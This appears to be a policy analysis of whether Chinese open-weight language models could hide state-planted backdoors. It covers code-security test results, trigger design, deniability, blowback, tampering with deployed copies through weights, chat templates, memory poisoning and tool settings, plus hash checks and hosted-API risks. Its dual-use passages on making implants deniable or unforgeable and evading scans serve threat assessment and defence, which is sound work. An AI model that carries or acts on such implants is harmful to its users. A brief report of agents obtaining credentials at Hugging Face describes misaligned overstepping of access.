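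An earlier CrowdStrike test provides some support. The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that 22.8 percent of the programs DeepSeek wrote for industrial control systems had flaws, and that 42.1 percent did when the request said Islamic State would run the systems. Beijing has no special reason to plant weaknesses in that group's software through a public chatbot. It seems more likely that the model wrote worse code because it was trained to treat the group as dangerous.

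Partial refusals are another possible cause. When Booz Allen asked MiniMax M2.5 for missile-telemetry software, the model's written reasoning cited a rule against helping with military systems, but it wrote the code anyway, with six imports of software libraries that did not exist. Such errors usually stop a program from running, which doesn't help an attacker, although someone could publish malware under one of the missing names. Rules against military work are not unique to China, and a Western model with a similar rule might make the same mistakes.

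The most direct evidence of a link to political training comes from Hirundo, which used behavioural unlearning (further training to make a model drop a particular behaviour) to remove Qwen3-Coder's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Afterwards, none of the three gaps in code security was statistically significant. Luria concludes that the vulnerability is in the weights and that removing the political alignment removes it.

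The conclusion about the weights is safe because Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the prompt. The conclusion about politics is less certain. With 190 apps in each group, the test would miss a real five-point gap more than 80 percent of the time, so unlearning could have shrunk the gap without eliminating it. Unlearning might also have changed how the model wrote code in general, although the share of working apps stayed about the same on ten other tasks. A model that had undergone the same amount of unlearning on an unrelated subject would be a useful control. In *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, Schneier (2026) wanted more details on how Hirundo had removed the bias.

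Spillover from political training also explains some of the results better than others. Such training could easily teach a model to disapprove of Falun Gong, but it is less obvious why it would teach a model to disapprove of an American agency's admin console. Kimi also refused politically sensitive requests, yet its code for the US agency was no worse. Political training therefore does not always damage code, and something in how Alibaba trained Qwen may explain why its results differed from Kimi's.

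### Evidence that would point to intent

A finding is evidence of sabotage only if sabotage would make it more likely than an accident would. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 percent chance that a flaw is deliberate. A finding that is equally likely either way leaves the estimate at 5 percent. One that is four times as likely under sabotage raises it to about 17 percent, and one that is 50 times as likely raises it to about 72 percent. The modest gaps that CrowdStrike and Hirundo measured barely change the estimate, because sabotage or an accident could produce them.

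A very precise trigger, like those that Huang and colleagues tested, would be much stronger evidence of sabotage. By contrast, in Hirundo's test, naming the US contractor made only about a quarter of the apps that would have been safe for the Chinese contractor unsafe (11 of every 41). Testers could look for an abrupt change by varying one detail at a time, for instance by comparing an American defence contractor with a Canadian one or with an American bakery. If the extra flaws appeared for one real company but not for its closest competitor, an accident would be hard to believe. A gradual change would not count as strongly against sabotage, because trained triggers can also be imprecise and a careful saboteur might make one so on purpose.

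Hirundo's modified model still had one significant gap between the US contractor and neutral customers, which Hirundo attributes to the type of organisation rather than the country. The original comparison between two defence contractors is therefore more informative than any comparison with a football club, because it holds the type of organisation roughly constant.

The kind of flaw also matters. A saboteur needs weaknesses that operatives can find and use from outside, whereas careless code also contains crashes, missing features and imports that don't exist. Hirundo's method is better than counting warnings from a code scanner because it counts only attacks that work. But the attacks come from a public benchmark, so anyone else could use the same weaknesses. A much more suspicious pattern would be one unusual mistake that kept appearing in the targeted customer's programs and took secret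 knowledge to exploit, as with the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG. None of the four companies has reported such a pattern.

Training records could settle the question. They might contain examples that pair American customers with flawed code, or show that reinforcement learning rewarded such code. Alibaba could let an outside auditor inspect the records, though the auditor would have to trust that they were complete. Outsiders can narrow down the cause by testing a base model from before the chat and political training. If the gap is already there, it probably came from the text the model first learned from. If it appears only later, both political training and sabotage remain possible.

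An independent laboratory could check whether the gap is real by repeating Hirundo's test on the same model. Tests on other models would then help explain it. If American models also write worse code for customers that their developers disapprove of, an accidental cause becomes more likely. Among Chinese models, Booz Allen's results range from no change to 130 percent. An outlier like Qwen could mean that one company cooperated with the state, but it could equally reflect differences in training or the small samples.

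### Deniability makes a flaw less useful

Even if the Qwen gap were deliberate, it would give an intelligence service very little help with any particular target. Of 100 apps the model wrote for American contractors, 70 would be hackable, but about 59 of those would have been hackable anyway. If a contractor had three such apps with independent risks, the chance that at least one was hackable would rise only from 93 to 97 percent.

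On these figures, the excuse would work because the sabotage would account for only about 16 percent of the contractor's hackable apps (11 of every 70), and nobody could tell which ones. The next table keeps Hirundo's 59 percent as the normal rate and varies the rate for the target. The last column gives the number of apps per group that testers would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between the two rates at the usual significance threshold.

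| Target's apps that are hackable | Extra hackable apps per 100 | Share of the target's hackable apps due to sabotage | Apps needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 2% | about 37,800 |
| 64% | 5 | 8% | about 1,480 |
| 70% | 11 | 16% | about 290 |
| 79% | 20 | 25% | about 80 |
| 89% | 30 | 34% | about 30 |

A saboteur who adds one hackable app per 100 is hard to catch but gains almost nothing, while one who adds 30 gains more but creates a difference that a tester could find in an afternoon. Open weights make detection easier, because testers can repeat the experiment as often as they like without the developer knowing.

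These numbers depend on Qwen3-Coder writing very insecure code for everybody. Suppose a better model normally produced hackable apps 1 percent of the time and did so 5 percent of the time for the target. The service would then have five times as many apps it could hack, and four-fifths of them would be hackable because of the sabotage. Testers would need about 280 apps per group to detect the difference, roughly as many as for the gap that Hirundo measured. As models improve, this kind of sabotage could therefore become more valuable, and the excuse that all models write bad code would become less convincing.

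The service could get more use from its sabotage by training the model to omit the same ordinary check whenever it writes code for an American contractor, so that operatives would know what to try. Although one missing check would look innocent, the same omission in hundreds of test programs would stand out, especially if it rarely appeared for other customers. Criminals and rival services could also exploit the flaw, and the contractor's own security tests might find it first.

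A flaw that only the service could exploit would avoid those problems. For example, the model could write login code that accepted a password known only to the service. Such a flaw would be easy to use on demand but almost impossible to explain as an accident, so the service would again face the risks of permanent evidence and exposure that come with a recognisable implant.

Operatives would also have to find the flawed program. They could not learn from the model which companies had used its code, and a contractor's internal software may not be reachable from the internet. If the service had to break into the network first, the sabotage would save it little work.

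Weak, scattered flaws make more sense for a service that wants as many openings as possible and doesn't much care where they are. If American contractors deployed 10,000 apps with Hirundo's rates, about 1,100 more would be hackable, and AI agents could search for them cheaply. This is the strongest case for deniable sabotage, and like the approach in the 1944 manual, it relies on numbers. But some 5,900 of the apps would be vulnerable anyway, so the service might do nearly as well by exploiting the model's accidental mistakes.

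Deniability may not protect the developer's business either. A court might demand proof of intent, but customers and governments can act on suspicion. Booz Allen called for a ban while admitting it had no proof of intent. Luria notes that by October 2026, House committees were investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor over their use of Chinese models. The US Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Chinese developers are losing some foreign trust even if every flaw was an accident, so a state that sabotaged a model could not count on keeping the developer's customers by calling the flaw an accident.

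## When a state depends on the same models

Blowback is harm that an operation does to the state that launched it. If a Chinese service hid an implant in a popular DeepSeek or Qwen model, Chinese city governments, hospitals and companies could run it too. How much the risk of blowback should deter the service depends on which copies those organizations run and whether the service could protect them without revealing the implant.

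### Who uses the models in China

Chinese officials adopted DeepSeek quickly. The company released R1 in January 2025. By early March, a Chinese think tank had counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed the company's models, as Thome (2025) reports in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. The city of Guiyang used DeepSeek in its emergency dispatch system. Ningbo Zhoushan Port said it was using R1 to recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals, and the car maker BYD put a driver-assistance system supported by DeepSeek into some of its cars.

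The People's Liberation Army (PLA) then began using DeepSeek in non-combat roles, according to a South China Morning Post report of 23 March 2025 cited in FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over about six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. A senior engineer involved in developing the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team used DeepSeek in its research. But the PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so dozens of documents show interest in DeepSeek rather than dependence on it.

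Ordinary Chinese users may be more exposed. In March 2026 millions of them connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to Chinese models such as Qwen, according to CNAS. An implant in one of those models could act on the user's files and accounts.

### Public weights or separate versions

Chinese institutions appear to run both public weights and specialised versions. The general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command uses a model called R1-70B to suggest treatments to doctors and keeps all the data on local servers, according to The Independent. The name matches a model that DeepSeek published in January 2025, so the hospital is probably running public weights. DeepSeek made that model by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and an implant in R1 might not have survived that training.

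The main document for civilian government is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (October 2025). For general tasks such as drafting documents, departments should use only market-tested products that their developers have registered with the regulator. For specialised tasks such as law enforcement, they may train their own versions. Classified systems come under separate secrecy rules. The guidelines do not recommend particular models or specify whether a registered product must have the same weights as the public release.

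The PLA and the defence industry also prefer specialised models. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence, Recorded Future judges it very likely that both have adapted models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, including American ones. One Chinese contractor claims to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public information. However, a durable implant can survive the further training used to specialise a model. A military model would be safe only if its makers had started from clean weights or removed the implant. No public evidence shows that any Chinese agency receives different base weights from everyone else.

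### Accidents at home

An implant could harm its owner's country if it accidentally affected a domestic user, or if an adversary discovered and used it.

The risk of accidents depends partly on how precise the trigger is, but even a perfectly precise trigger can be badly chosen. Suppose the implant acts when a prompt names a particular American defence agency. Few people in China would type that name by chance, but PLA intelligence analysts would type it routinely, and it would appear often in the foreign documents they fed to the model. If the implant introduced subtle errors, it would corrupt the analysts' reports on the agency the service wanted to harm. A Chinese company writing software for an American customer could also set it off.

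A trigger that nobody would type by accident avoids this problem, but the service must then deliver it to the target. Such a trigger also doesn't protect against an adversary who learns it.

### How someone took over the Juniper backdoor

The best illustration of a hostile takeover is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) designed. Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot predict. Dual_EC_DRBG produces them from a secret number, s, and two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result.

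In each round, the generator calculates sQ and releases most of it as output. It also calculates sP, from which it takes the next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the constants picked them so that P = dQ, and kept d private. Then:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

An eavesdropper who knows d can therefore turn one output into the generator's next secret number and predict everything that follows. Each output is missing 16 bits, so the eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. The Microsoft researchers warned about this backdoor in 2007, and the Snowden documents later pointed to it, but nobody has published d.

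In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that ran its NetScreen firewalls. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed that ScreenOS used the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own value for the constant Q, and that someone had replaced that value in 2012. Whoever knew the secret number behind the new Q could decrypt private network traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper had meant to disguise the generator's output with a second generator, but a programming error disabled that protection. US government agencies were among Juniper's customers. Bloomberg News reported in 2021 that the hackers were linked to the Chinese government.

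The intruders changed one constant in a design that could hold a backdoor, which gave them control of the backdoor without stealing the NSA's secret number. This was much less conspicuous than adding a spying program.

This part of the story applies only loosely to open weights. Anyone can train a new implant into a copy of a clean model, so an existing one would save an adversary little work. The greater danger is that an adversary would find the original trigger and use it on Chinese organisations running the original weights. For example, the adversary could email the trigger to an AI agent at a port, without persuading anyone to install a different model.

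### Nobody but us

American officials use the term "nobody but us", or NOBUS, for a weakness that they think they can exploit and their rivals can't. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the example in 2013 of a flaw that only someone with acres of supercomputers could use. Leaving such a flaw in place seems safe while rivals lack the means to exploit it, but it can become unsafe if they buy better computers or find an easier method.

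Dual_EC_DRBG looked like an excellent NOBUS weakness because exploiting it required the secret value d, which was impractical to calculate from the published constants. An implant with an ordinary trigger phrase is a much worse one, because the phrase works like a password that others can learn. A scanner such as Microsoft's may extract it from the model, and anyone who records one attack can reuse it.

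To qualify as NOBUS, an implant would have to meet three conditions:

1. People with the weights must be unable to work out a trigger.
2. A trigger recorded in one attack must not work against anyone else.
3. Nobody must be able to get the same effect by using a rough imitation of the trigger.

A digital signature could in principle meet all three. The service would sign a message naming the victim and the date, and the model would act only if the signature was valid. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues designed a backdoor like this for simpler networks, and seeing its signed inputs doesn't help anyone forge a new one. But their design hides the signature check only from people who can query the network without seeing its weights. Someone with the weights might find the check and prove it was there, even if they couldn't use it.

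Building one into a language model would also be difficult. Kaneko's experiments suggest that a model cannot learn a hard cryptographic rule from examples, so the service would probably have to write the check directly into the weights. An agent with tools could verify a signature by running ordinary software, but the owner could see the command. An implant that met the NOBUS conditions would protect Chinese users from foreign services, but it would be unusually hard to explain as an accident.

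### Sparing domestic users

The simplest way for the service to try to avoid blowback would be to train the implant to leave domestic users alone, for example by staying idle whenever the system prompt is in Chinese. This safeguard is stronger than it looks, because an adversary who can only send emails to a Chinese agent usually can't change its system prompt.

Exempting prompts that contain Chinese would still leave gaps, because Chinese companies write English prompts for foreign customers and programmers often copy English prompts from public projects. Once foreigners discovered the rule, they could protect themselves by adding a sentence of Chinese. The exemption would also be incriminating, because a flaw that disappeared completely whenever the prompt was in Chinese would be hard to blame on training data.

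### Clean copies for official use

A more thorough solution is to give Chinese agencies a clean version of the model. The government's 2025 guidelines would make this easier, because they allow provinces to run models centrally for the governments below them and say that counties should in principle use the same models as the level above. The service could protect thousands of offices by supplying the clean version to a few dozen data centres.

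Secrecy rules also give a state a cover story for supplying its officials with a separate version of a model. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the controls Beijing proposed in October 2026 would ban the export of models trained on key sensitive state data, and of AI agents serving national defence and core government work. Officials who received a special version of Qwen would therefore have no reason to suspect a problem with the public one.

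But every clean copy would be evidence against the public release, because investigators could compare the two. They usually lack such a trustworthy reference when they suspect the original developer. If the service had made the public version by adding an implant to the clean one, subtracting the clean weights from the public ones would leave little except the implant.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of copies. Suppose each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level governments has an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing its copy to a hacker or a disloyal employee. The chance that at least one copy gets out within five years is:

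1 − 0.99^(31 × 5) ≈ 79 percent

With only five recipients, the figure would be about 22 percent. These rates are invented, but foreign services already try to break into government networks, and a service that stole a clean copy might keep quiet. It could compare that copy with the public version, find the trigger and use it against Chinese companies still running the public version.

The service could make the comparison harder by training the clean version on different material, so that the implant was only one of many differences. A specialised military model would be trained on different material anyway. Clean copies would therefore work fairly well for a handful of sensitive agencies, but poorly for a whole economy. BYD, the ports and millions of OpenClaw users would need them too, and a version that widely available would soon reach foreigners.

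### Agencies that do not consult one another

This assumes that the people who plant the implant care about the people it might hurt. An intelligence service might not tell the PLA or the city of Guiyang what it had done, since every official who knew could leak it. Suppose an implant would bring the service 10 units of benefit and do the country an expected 40 units of harm, 5 of which would fall on the service. The service would have a net gain of 5 from going ahead, even though the country as a whole would have a net loss of 30.

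This is a convincing reason to doubt that the risk of blowback would prevent sabotage, but it also makes blowback more likely. Agencies that didn't know about the implant would not ask for clean copies, and some would build new systems on the sabotaged model.

If the suspicions about Dual_EC_DRBG are right, the United States did something similar with less excuse. The NSA was responsible for protecting American government communications as well as intercepting foreign ones, and NIST, which had approved the generator, wrote its standards for federal agencies. The risk of blowback was therefore as plain to the NSA as to anyone, and the agency apparently accepted it, perhaps because it trusted that nobody else could find d. In 2014 outside reviewers told NIST that it must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The case shows the harm blowback can do, but it also suggests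 that the risk does not always deter an intelligence service.

### Beijing's debate over open releases

The debate within China over open models is some indirect evidence of how Beijing weighs such risks. In May 2026 Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system that would let developers release basic open-source tools after a simple filing but require them to keep the most sensitive models private or within China. The commerce ministry then talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

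In a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping said countries should encourage open source and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) takes this as a sign that the government wants both and has not settled how to balance them. Webster points out that the government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so it presumably found their risks acceptable. He thinks that judgment might change if open models became good enough at hacking to endanger critical Chinese systems. Uren doubts that Beijing will be comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

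The draft export controls followed on 16 October. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that they could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), a size that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed. But the commerce ministry said that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, approved almost as soon as the developer reports them, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. So would access through apps and APIs, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). Public consultation ran until 15 November.

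For now, the Chinese government values openness enough to let the releases continue, but it is building a procedure it could use to stop them. According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the government is "making clear that it can" do so.

In these public discussions, the officials worry about losing valuable technology and about what hackers could do with a capable model, but they do not discuss implants. A government planning to use its best open models for sabotage would want foreigners to adopt them as widely as possible, and restricting exports would work against that. The generous treatment of open source fits a sabotage plan better, but it fits the ordinary commercial reasons for openness just as well. The worry about hackers is more informative, because it means that Chinese officials already think others could turn a public release against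 China.

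## Breaking in and altering the target's own copy

An intelligence service can avoid the blowback from a public implant by breaking into the target's systems after the target has installed a model and altering only that copy. The developer doesn't need to cooperate or even know, so the model can come from any country. A Chinese service could tamper with a US defence contractor's copy of an American model, and a ban on Chinese models would not prevent this.

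### What an intruder can change

The most obvious thing to change is the weights file. Kaplan points out that anyone who can write to the machine can swap the weights for a sabotaged version of the same model. Some systems also let an intruder add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies how the model behaves. Adding an adapter is much less conspicuous than replacing the whole file. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of GLM-5 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, which would take more than three hours to send over a one-gigabit connection.

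An intruder could also change the prompt template, a small program that puts the conversation into the model's input format. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested altered templates on 18 models. When a trigger appeared, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent on average, but without it their performance did not measurably change. The weights were identical to the originals, and the altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face.

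Many agents keep a memory of earlier work or look things up in a store of documents. Matsuoka reviews an experiment called AgentPoison, in which researchers tampered with less than 0.1 percent of the stored material. The attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on average, and normal performance fell by less than 1 percent. In another experiment, MINJA, the attackers got false records into an agent's memory just by sending it queries, so tampering with memory may not require a break-in.

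Tool settings determine which programs an agent can use and what it runs when it starts. Attackers already exploit these settings. In May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through about 323 JavaScript packages and wrote itself into the settings of coding agents, so it ran again at the start of each session.

The attacker can also tamper with the source from which the target downloads its software. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered files on the update servers of AOMEI, a backup software company, so that its program downloaded malware. According to Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026), the attackers restored the authentic files after only five to ten minutes each time.

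Model platforms face the same danger. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials that let them change some of the company's code. Security controls blocked their attempt to use the company's automated build system, and a forensic check found that no altered model had reached the public.

### The Order 66 analysis

Matsuoka's analysis is named after "Order 66" in *Star Wars*, a command that activates chips implanted in an army of clones, who then turn on their commanders. In the AI version, many agents carry a dormant rule to delete everything they can reach, and a later message triggers it.

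This can cause a lasting disaster only if all six of these conditions hold: someone has implanted the rule, it survives until needed, something triggers it, the agents have the authority to act, that authority covers something valuable, and the victims fail to contain the damage and recover.

The rule can reach many agents through a common release, later tampering with their memory or settings, or transmission from one agent to another. Scanning new releases for implants protects against only the first. Later tampering may leave the weights "pristine", as Matsuoka puts it, so scanning them or checking them against the original file's hash would not reveal it. Such tampering may also be easier to carry out than hiding an implant in the weights, and easier to undo, because the owner can rebuild the memory or settings from clean records.

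Poisoning one agent's private memory harms only that agent's owner, which is a major advantage for an intelligence service that wants to sabotage one ministry. Matsuoka is concerned with mass destruction and therefore counts this as a limitation.

### Control over a single copy

An intruder can choose the victim, see which model it runs, alter that model after training is finished, and pick a trigger that comes up there every day. This avoids much of the uncertainty of putting an implant in a public release, which in the earlier example had only a 6 percent chance of ever acting on its target. If the break-in had a 30 percent chance of success and the altered copy an 80 percent chance of working, the operation would have a 24 percent chance overall. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

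The trigger can also be much cruder, because a single organisation's copy handles far fewer requests than a popular public model. At 10,000 requests a day, the misfire rate that caused 100 accidents a day in the earlier example would cause one every 1,000 days. The intruder might not need a trigger at all if the aim is to make the model worse for everyone who uses that copy.

Attackers can choose when to act for as long as they keep access. As in the SolarWinds operation, they can wait, act during a crisis, or call off the attack if their government changes its mind.

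The intruder can restore the original file afterward. The AOMEI attackers did this after every burst, and Google's researchers said they had never seen an attack on a software supplier with such short windows. The tampering was still discovered because the victims' computers had recorded what happened. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram, 2026) reports that on 28 May, ManageEngine's security software recorded the backup program installing a remote-control tool on a customer's machine, and then found the same thing at an unrelated customer in another country.

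Removal also leaves less for later investigators to find. Thousands of people may archive a public model, but the only copies of an altered one may be on the victim's servers and in its backups. If nobody keeps one, investigators with better detectors in 2036 will have nothing to examine. The attacker's own country doesn't run the altered copy, so there is little risk of blowback.

### Who gets the blame

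A victim whose model starts producing sabotaged code may suspect the developer. How much this helps the attacker depends on who developed the model. If a Chinese intelligence service altered an American company's copy of Qwen, suspicion would fall on Alibaba and therefore on China. Altering an American model would serve China better, because suspicion would fall on an American developer. Another state could tamper with a copy of Qwen to frame China.

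The AOMEI case shows how easily people can misplace blame at first. Attackers altered files on AOMEI's own servers and struck at least twice more after the first warning. *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026) reports, citing ManageEngine, that AOMEI initially thought someone had intercepted its updates on the way to customers.

### Winning access and keeping it

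However, the service has to break into each target separately, whereas one published model can reach thousands of organisations. It must also keep its access or find a way back in. If defenders have a 20 percent chance each year of discovering and evicting an intruder, the intruder has a 33 percent chance of still being there after five years.

A service that needs only one of several similar targets can spread this risk by breaking into more than one. With five independent footholds, the chance that at least one survives for five years is about 86 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because footholds that rely on the same methods are not independent. When one victim discovers the intruders and governments publish the details, the other victims know what to look for.

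Tampering with the model can also expose the intruder. The owner's logs may show an unexpected login or a changed file, though an intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete those logs. Logs stored on a separate system are much better evidence because the intruder would have to break into that system too.

### What a hash comparison proves

If the hash of the owner's file matches a trustworthy reference, the file is almost certainly unaltered. If it doesn't match, the owner has a different version or somebody has changed the file. An investigator can use a mismatch to show that the copy on the owner's server was not what the developer released, which can help clear the developer.

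The comparison cannot reveal an implant the developer put in before publication. It also covers only the file the owner hashes, as the table shows.

| What the attacker alters | Does the hash of the weights file reveal it? | Does reinstalling the original weights remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Yes | Yes |
| Separate adapter | No | No |
| Prompt template | Only if it is in the same file | Only if it is in the same file |
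| Stored memory | No | No |
| Tool settings | No | No |
| Weights at the download source | Yes, if the reference comes from elsewhere | Only if the new copy comes from a clean source |

In GGUF, the most common format for compressed models, the prompt template and the weights share one file, so altering either changes the file's hash. But outsiders usually make the GGUF versions, as Fogel and colleagues note, so the developer's hash can't be used to check them. The outsider's hash can confirm only that the file is the one the outsider uploaded.

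A reference hash is also useless if the attacker can change it. Santharam and colleagues found that AOMEI's program did not cryptographically authenticate the configuration files that specified what to download. Similarly, an owner who gets a model and its reference hash from the same compromised server could find that they match because the attacker changed both.

Even a reliable check covers only the moment when it runs. If an owner checks a file once a day at a random time, and an attacker alters it for ten minutes and then restores it, the check has about a 0.7 percent chance of catching the change. Checking the file every time the model loads would help, but wouldn't reveal changes to a model already running in memory.

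A matching hash could even mislead investigators. If an agent misbehaves and its weights match the published ones, the victim may conclude that the developer put an implant in them, when the cause is a poisoned memory. One test is to run the same weights with a clean template, an empty memory and standard tool settings. If the misbehaviour stops, the cause is probably in the original setup, but an implant in the weights would also stay idle if its trigger had been in the old memory. Investigators should therefore also run a different, trusted model in the original setup. If that model misbehaves too, an implant is much less likely.

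### Volt Typhoon

The best public evidence of how China prepares for sabotage comes from Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. China has denied involvement. Microsoft and the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) exposed the group on 24 May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

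In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (7 February 2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI confirmed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had broken into multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. Some of the victims were in Guam, which hosts major American military bases. The agencies assessed "with high confidence" that the hackers were positioning themselves to reach and disrupt the systems that control physical equipment.

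The agencies inferred the hackers' purpose from their choice of targets and their behaviour. After stealing passwords, the hackers mostly stayed quiet and took little other data, which would be odd for spies. In one case they reached a control system and were in a position to move to a second. The agencies did not report that the group had disrupted anything.

CISA and its partners had seen signs that the group had kept some footholds for at least five years, which puts the earliest at about 2019 or before. Bamber and Shelley date the known campaign from mid-2021. Few AI models remain in use for five years, so a foothold can outlast several generations of models running on the same network.

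The hackers worked to maintain this access. In one organisation they probably stole the central password database from three servers over four years. In October 2026 researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, described a system they call Silent Train, which the group has used since late 2023 to hide its connections by routing them through short-lived chains of hijacked routers and other devices. The hackers could rebuild a chain in less than two minutes, and sessions lasted about four hours on average, according to Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims. Energy Department facilities were also affected, according to sources cited by DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*.

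Michael Horka, the lead researcher, stresses how much effort went into just concealing the operations. But Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that Western and Japanese agencies have described such hidden networks as a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable" way to connect. Both can be true, because each connection may cost little even if running the whole system takes a skilled, permanent staff.

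China also breaks into computer systems to collect intelligence. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the security company Silent Push says is believed to work for China's Ministry of State Security, has spied on the United States and more than 80 other countries.

### What an altered model adds to an intrusion

Volt Typhoon's methods suggest that an intruder may have little reason to alter the model. The group relies on stolen accounts and on tools already installed in the victim's network, and avoids leaving malware that could set off an alarm. An altered weights file would be the kind of evidence it tries not to leave. An intruder who wants to shut off a water pump and already controls it gains nothing by sabotaging a chatbot in the same building.

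An altered model is more useful when the damage has to look like ordinary work. It could add weaknesses to software that the victim then sells to others, or introduce errors into analysis that officials rely on. It would also keep working after defenders had closed off the intruder's way in, unless they checked the model too. An intruder could get some of these advantages by editing the code or the reports directly, so the case for altering the model is strongest when people review those files carefully but trust what the model gives them.

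### How far known operations reveal a preference

In *The Cyber Gap*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that China built its hacking apparatus to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a conflict. Volt Typhoon fits this account well. But the evidence that China has compared its options and prefers intrusion to sabotage through open weights is weaker than it looks.

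Outsiders can count only the operations that somebody discovers. Suppose a state ran 20 intrusions and put implants in five models, and investigators had a 50 percent chance of finding each intrusion but a 2 percent chance of finding each implant. They would find about ten intrusions and, with 90 percent probability, no implants. A state that uses both methods can therefore appear to strongly prefer the one that is easier to detect. Even the record of intrusions is incomplete. Horka warned that the findings on Silent Train "should not be interpreted as a complete census" of the group's activity.

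The dates are also a problem. Volt Typhoon established its oldest known footholds by about 2019, when hardly any organisation relied on a large language model. The planners were not choosing intrusion over sabotaged open weights, because no popular Chinese model existed yet. The group's continued work through 2026 is better evidence, since by then Chinese models were among the most widely used. That work suggests that intrusion still gives the Chinese state access to American infrastructure, so the state has less need of an implant for those targets.

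A state with less need for an implant might still use one, because it can use several methods at once. Volt Typhoon was already using Silent Train before US authorities disrupted another of its networks, the KV Botnet, in early 2024, and it then relied on Silent Train more heavily. A service that keeps a backup way in might also see some value in an implant as a third.

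## Hosted chatbots and APIs as a channel for collection and manipulation

Collecting material through a hosted service doesn't require breaking into a network and staying there unnoticed, because users send their material to the service voluntarily. If the provider is a Chinese company with servers in China, an intelligence service could demand that material or ask the company to change the answers one customer receives. The publisher of open weights can't collect what users enter into a copy on somebody else's machine or change the answers that copy gives. The tradecraft argument's premise that a state has better alternatives to sabotaging weights is therefore strongest for targets that use a Chinese hosted service.

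### Following one request

Suppose an engineer at a shipping company uploads a contract and asks a DeepSeek model to summarise it. The engineer could use DeepSeek's own service, an American cloud company that runs DeepSeek's published weights, or a copy of the model running on the shipping company's computers.

| Step | DeepSeek's service | American cloud company | Own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
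| Opening an account | DeepSeek gets an email address or phone number | The cloud company gets the customer's details | No outside account |
| Connecting | DeepSeek gets the network address, which gives a rough location, and sometimes device details | The cloud company gets these | The connection stays inside the network |
| Sending the prompt and contract | DeepSeek gets the full text of both | The cloud company gets both | Both stay inside the network |
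| Producing the answer | DeepSeek chooses the model, system prompt and filters | The cloud company chooses them | The shipping company chooses them |
| Keeping records | DeepSeek decides what to store | The cloud company decides, within its contract | The shipping company decides |

An API reveals less about individuals than an app does. The provider sees the customer's access key and the address of the customer's server, but may not learn which employee asked the question. The submitted text often identifies people anyway, as when it is a contract that includes the names of the parties.

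Agents send the provider much more data than chatbots do. Each request from an agent usually includes the conversation so far, along with the files the agent has opened and the results of the commands it has run. Over a few weeks, a coding agent could send the provider much of a company's code without anyone deciding to upload it.

### Changing the answers for one customer

A provider that knows which account sent a request can treat that account differently. It could add a hidden instruction to the system prompt, send the request to another model or edit the answer before the customer sees it. DeepSeek's service was already filtering answers after the model wrote them in early 2025. According to Just Security, most of the service's censorship came from these filters, and the downloadable model showed fewer signs of it. The filters applied to all users, but similar software could be applied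 to a single customer.

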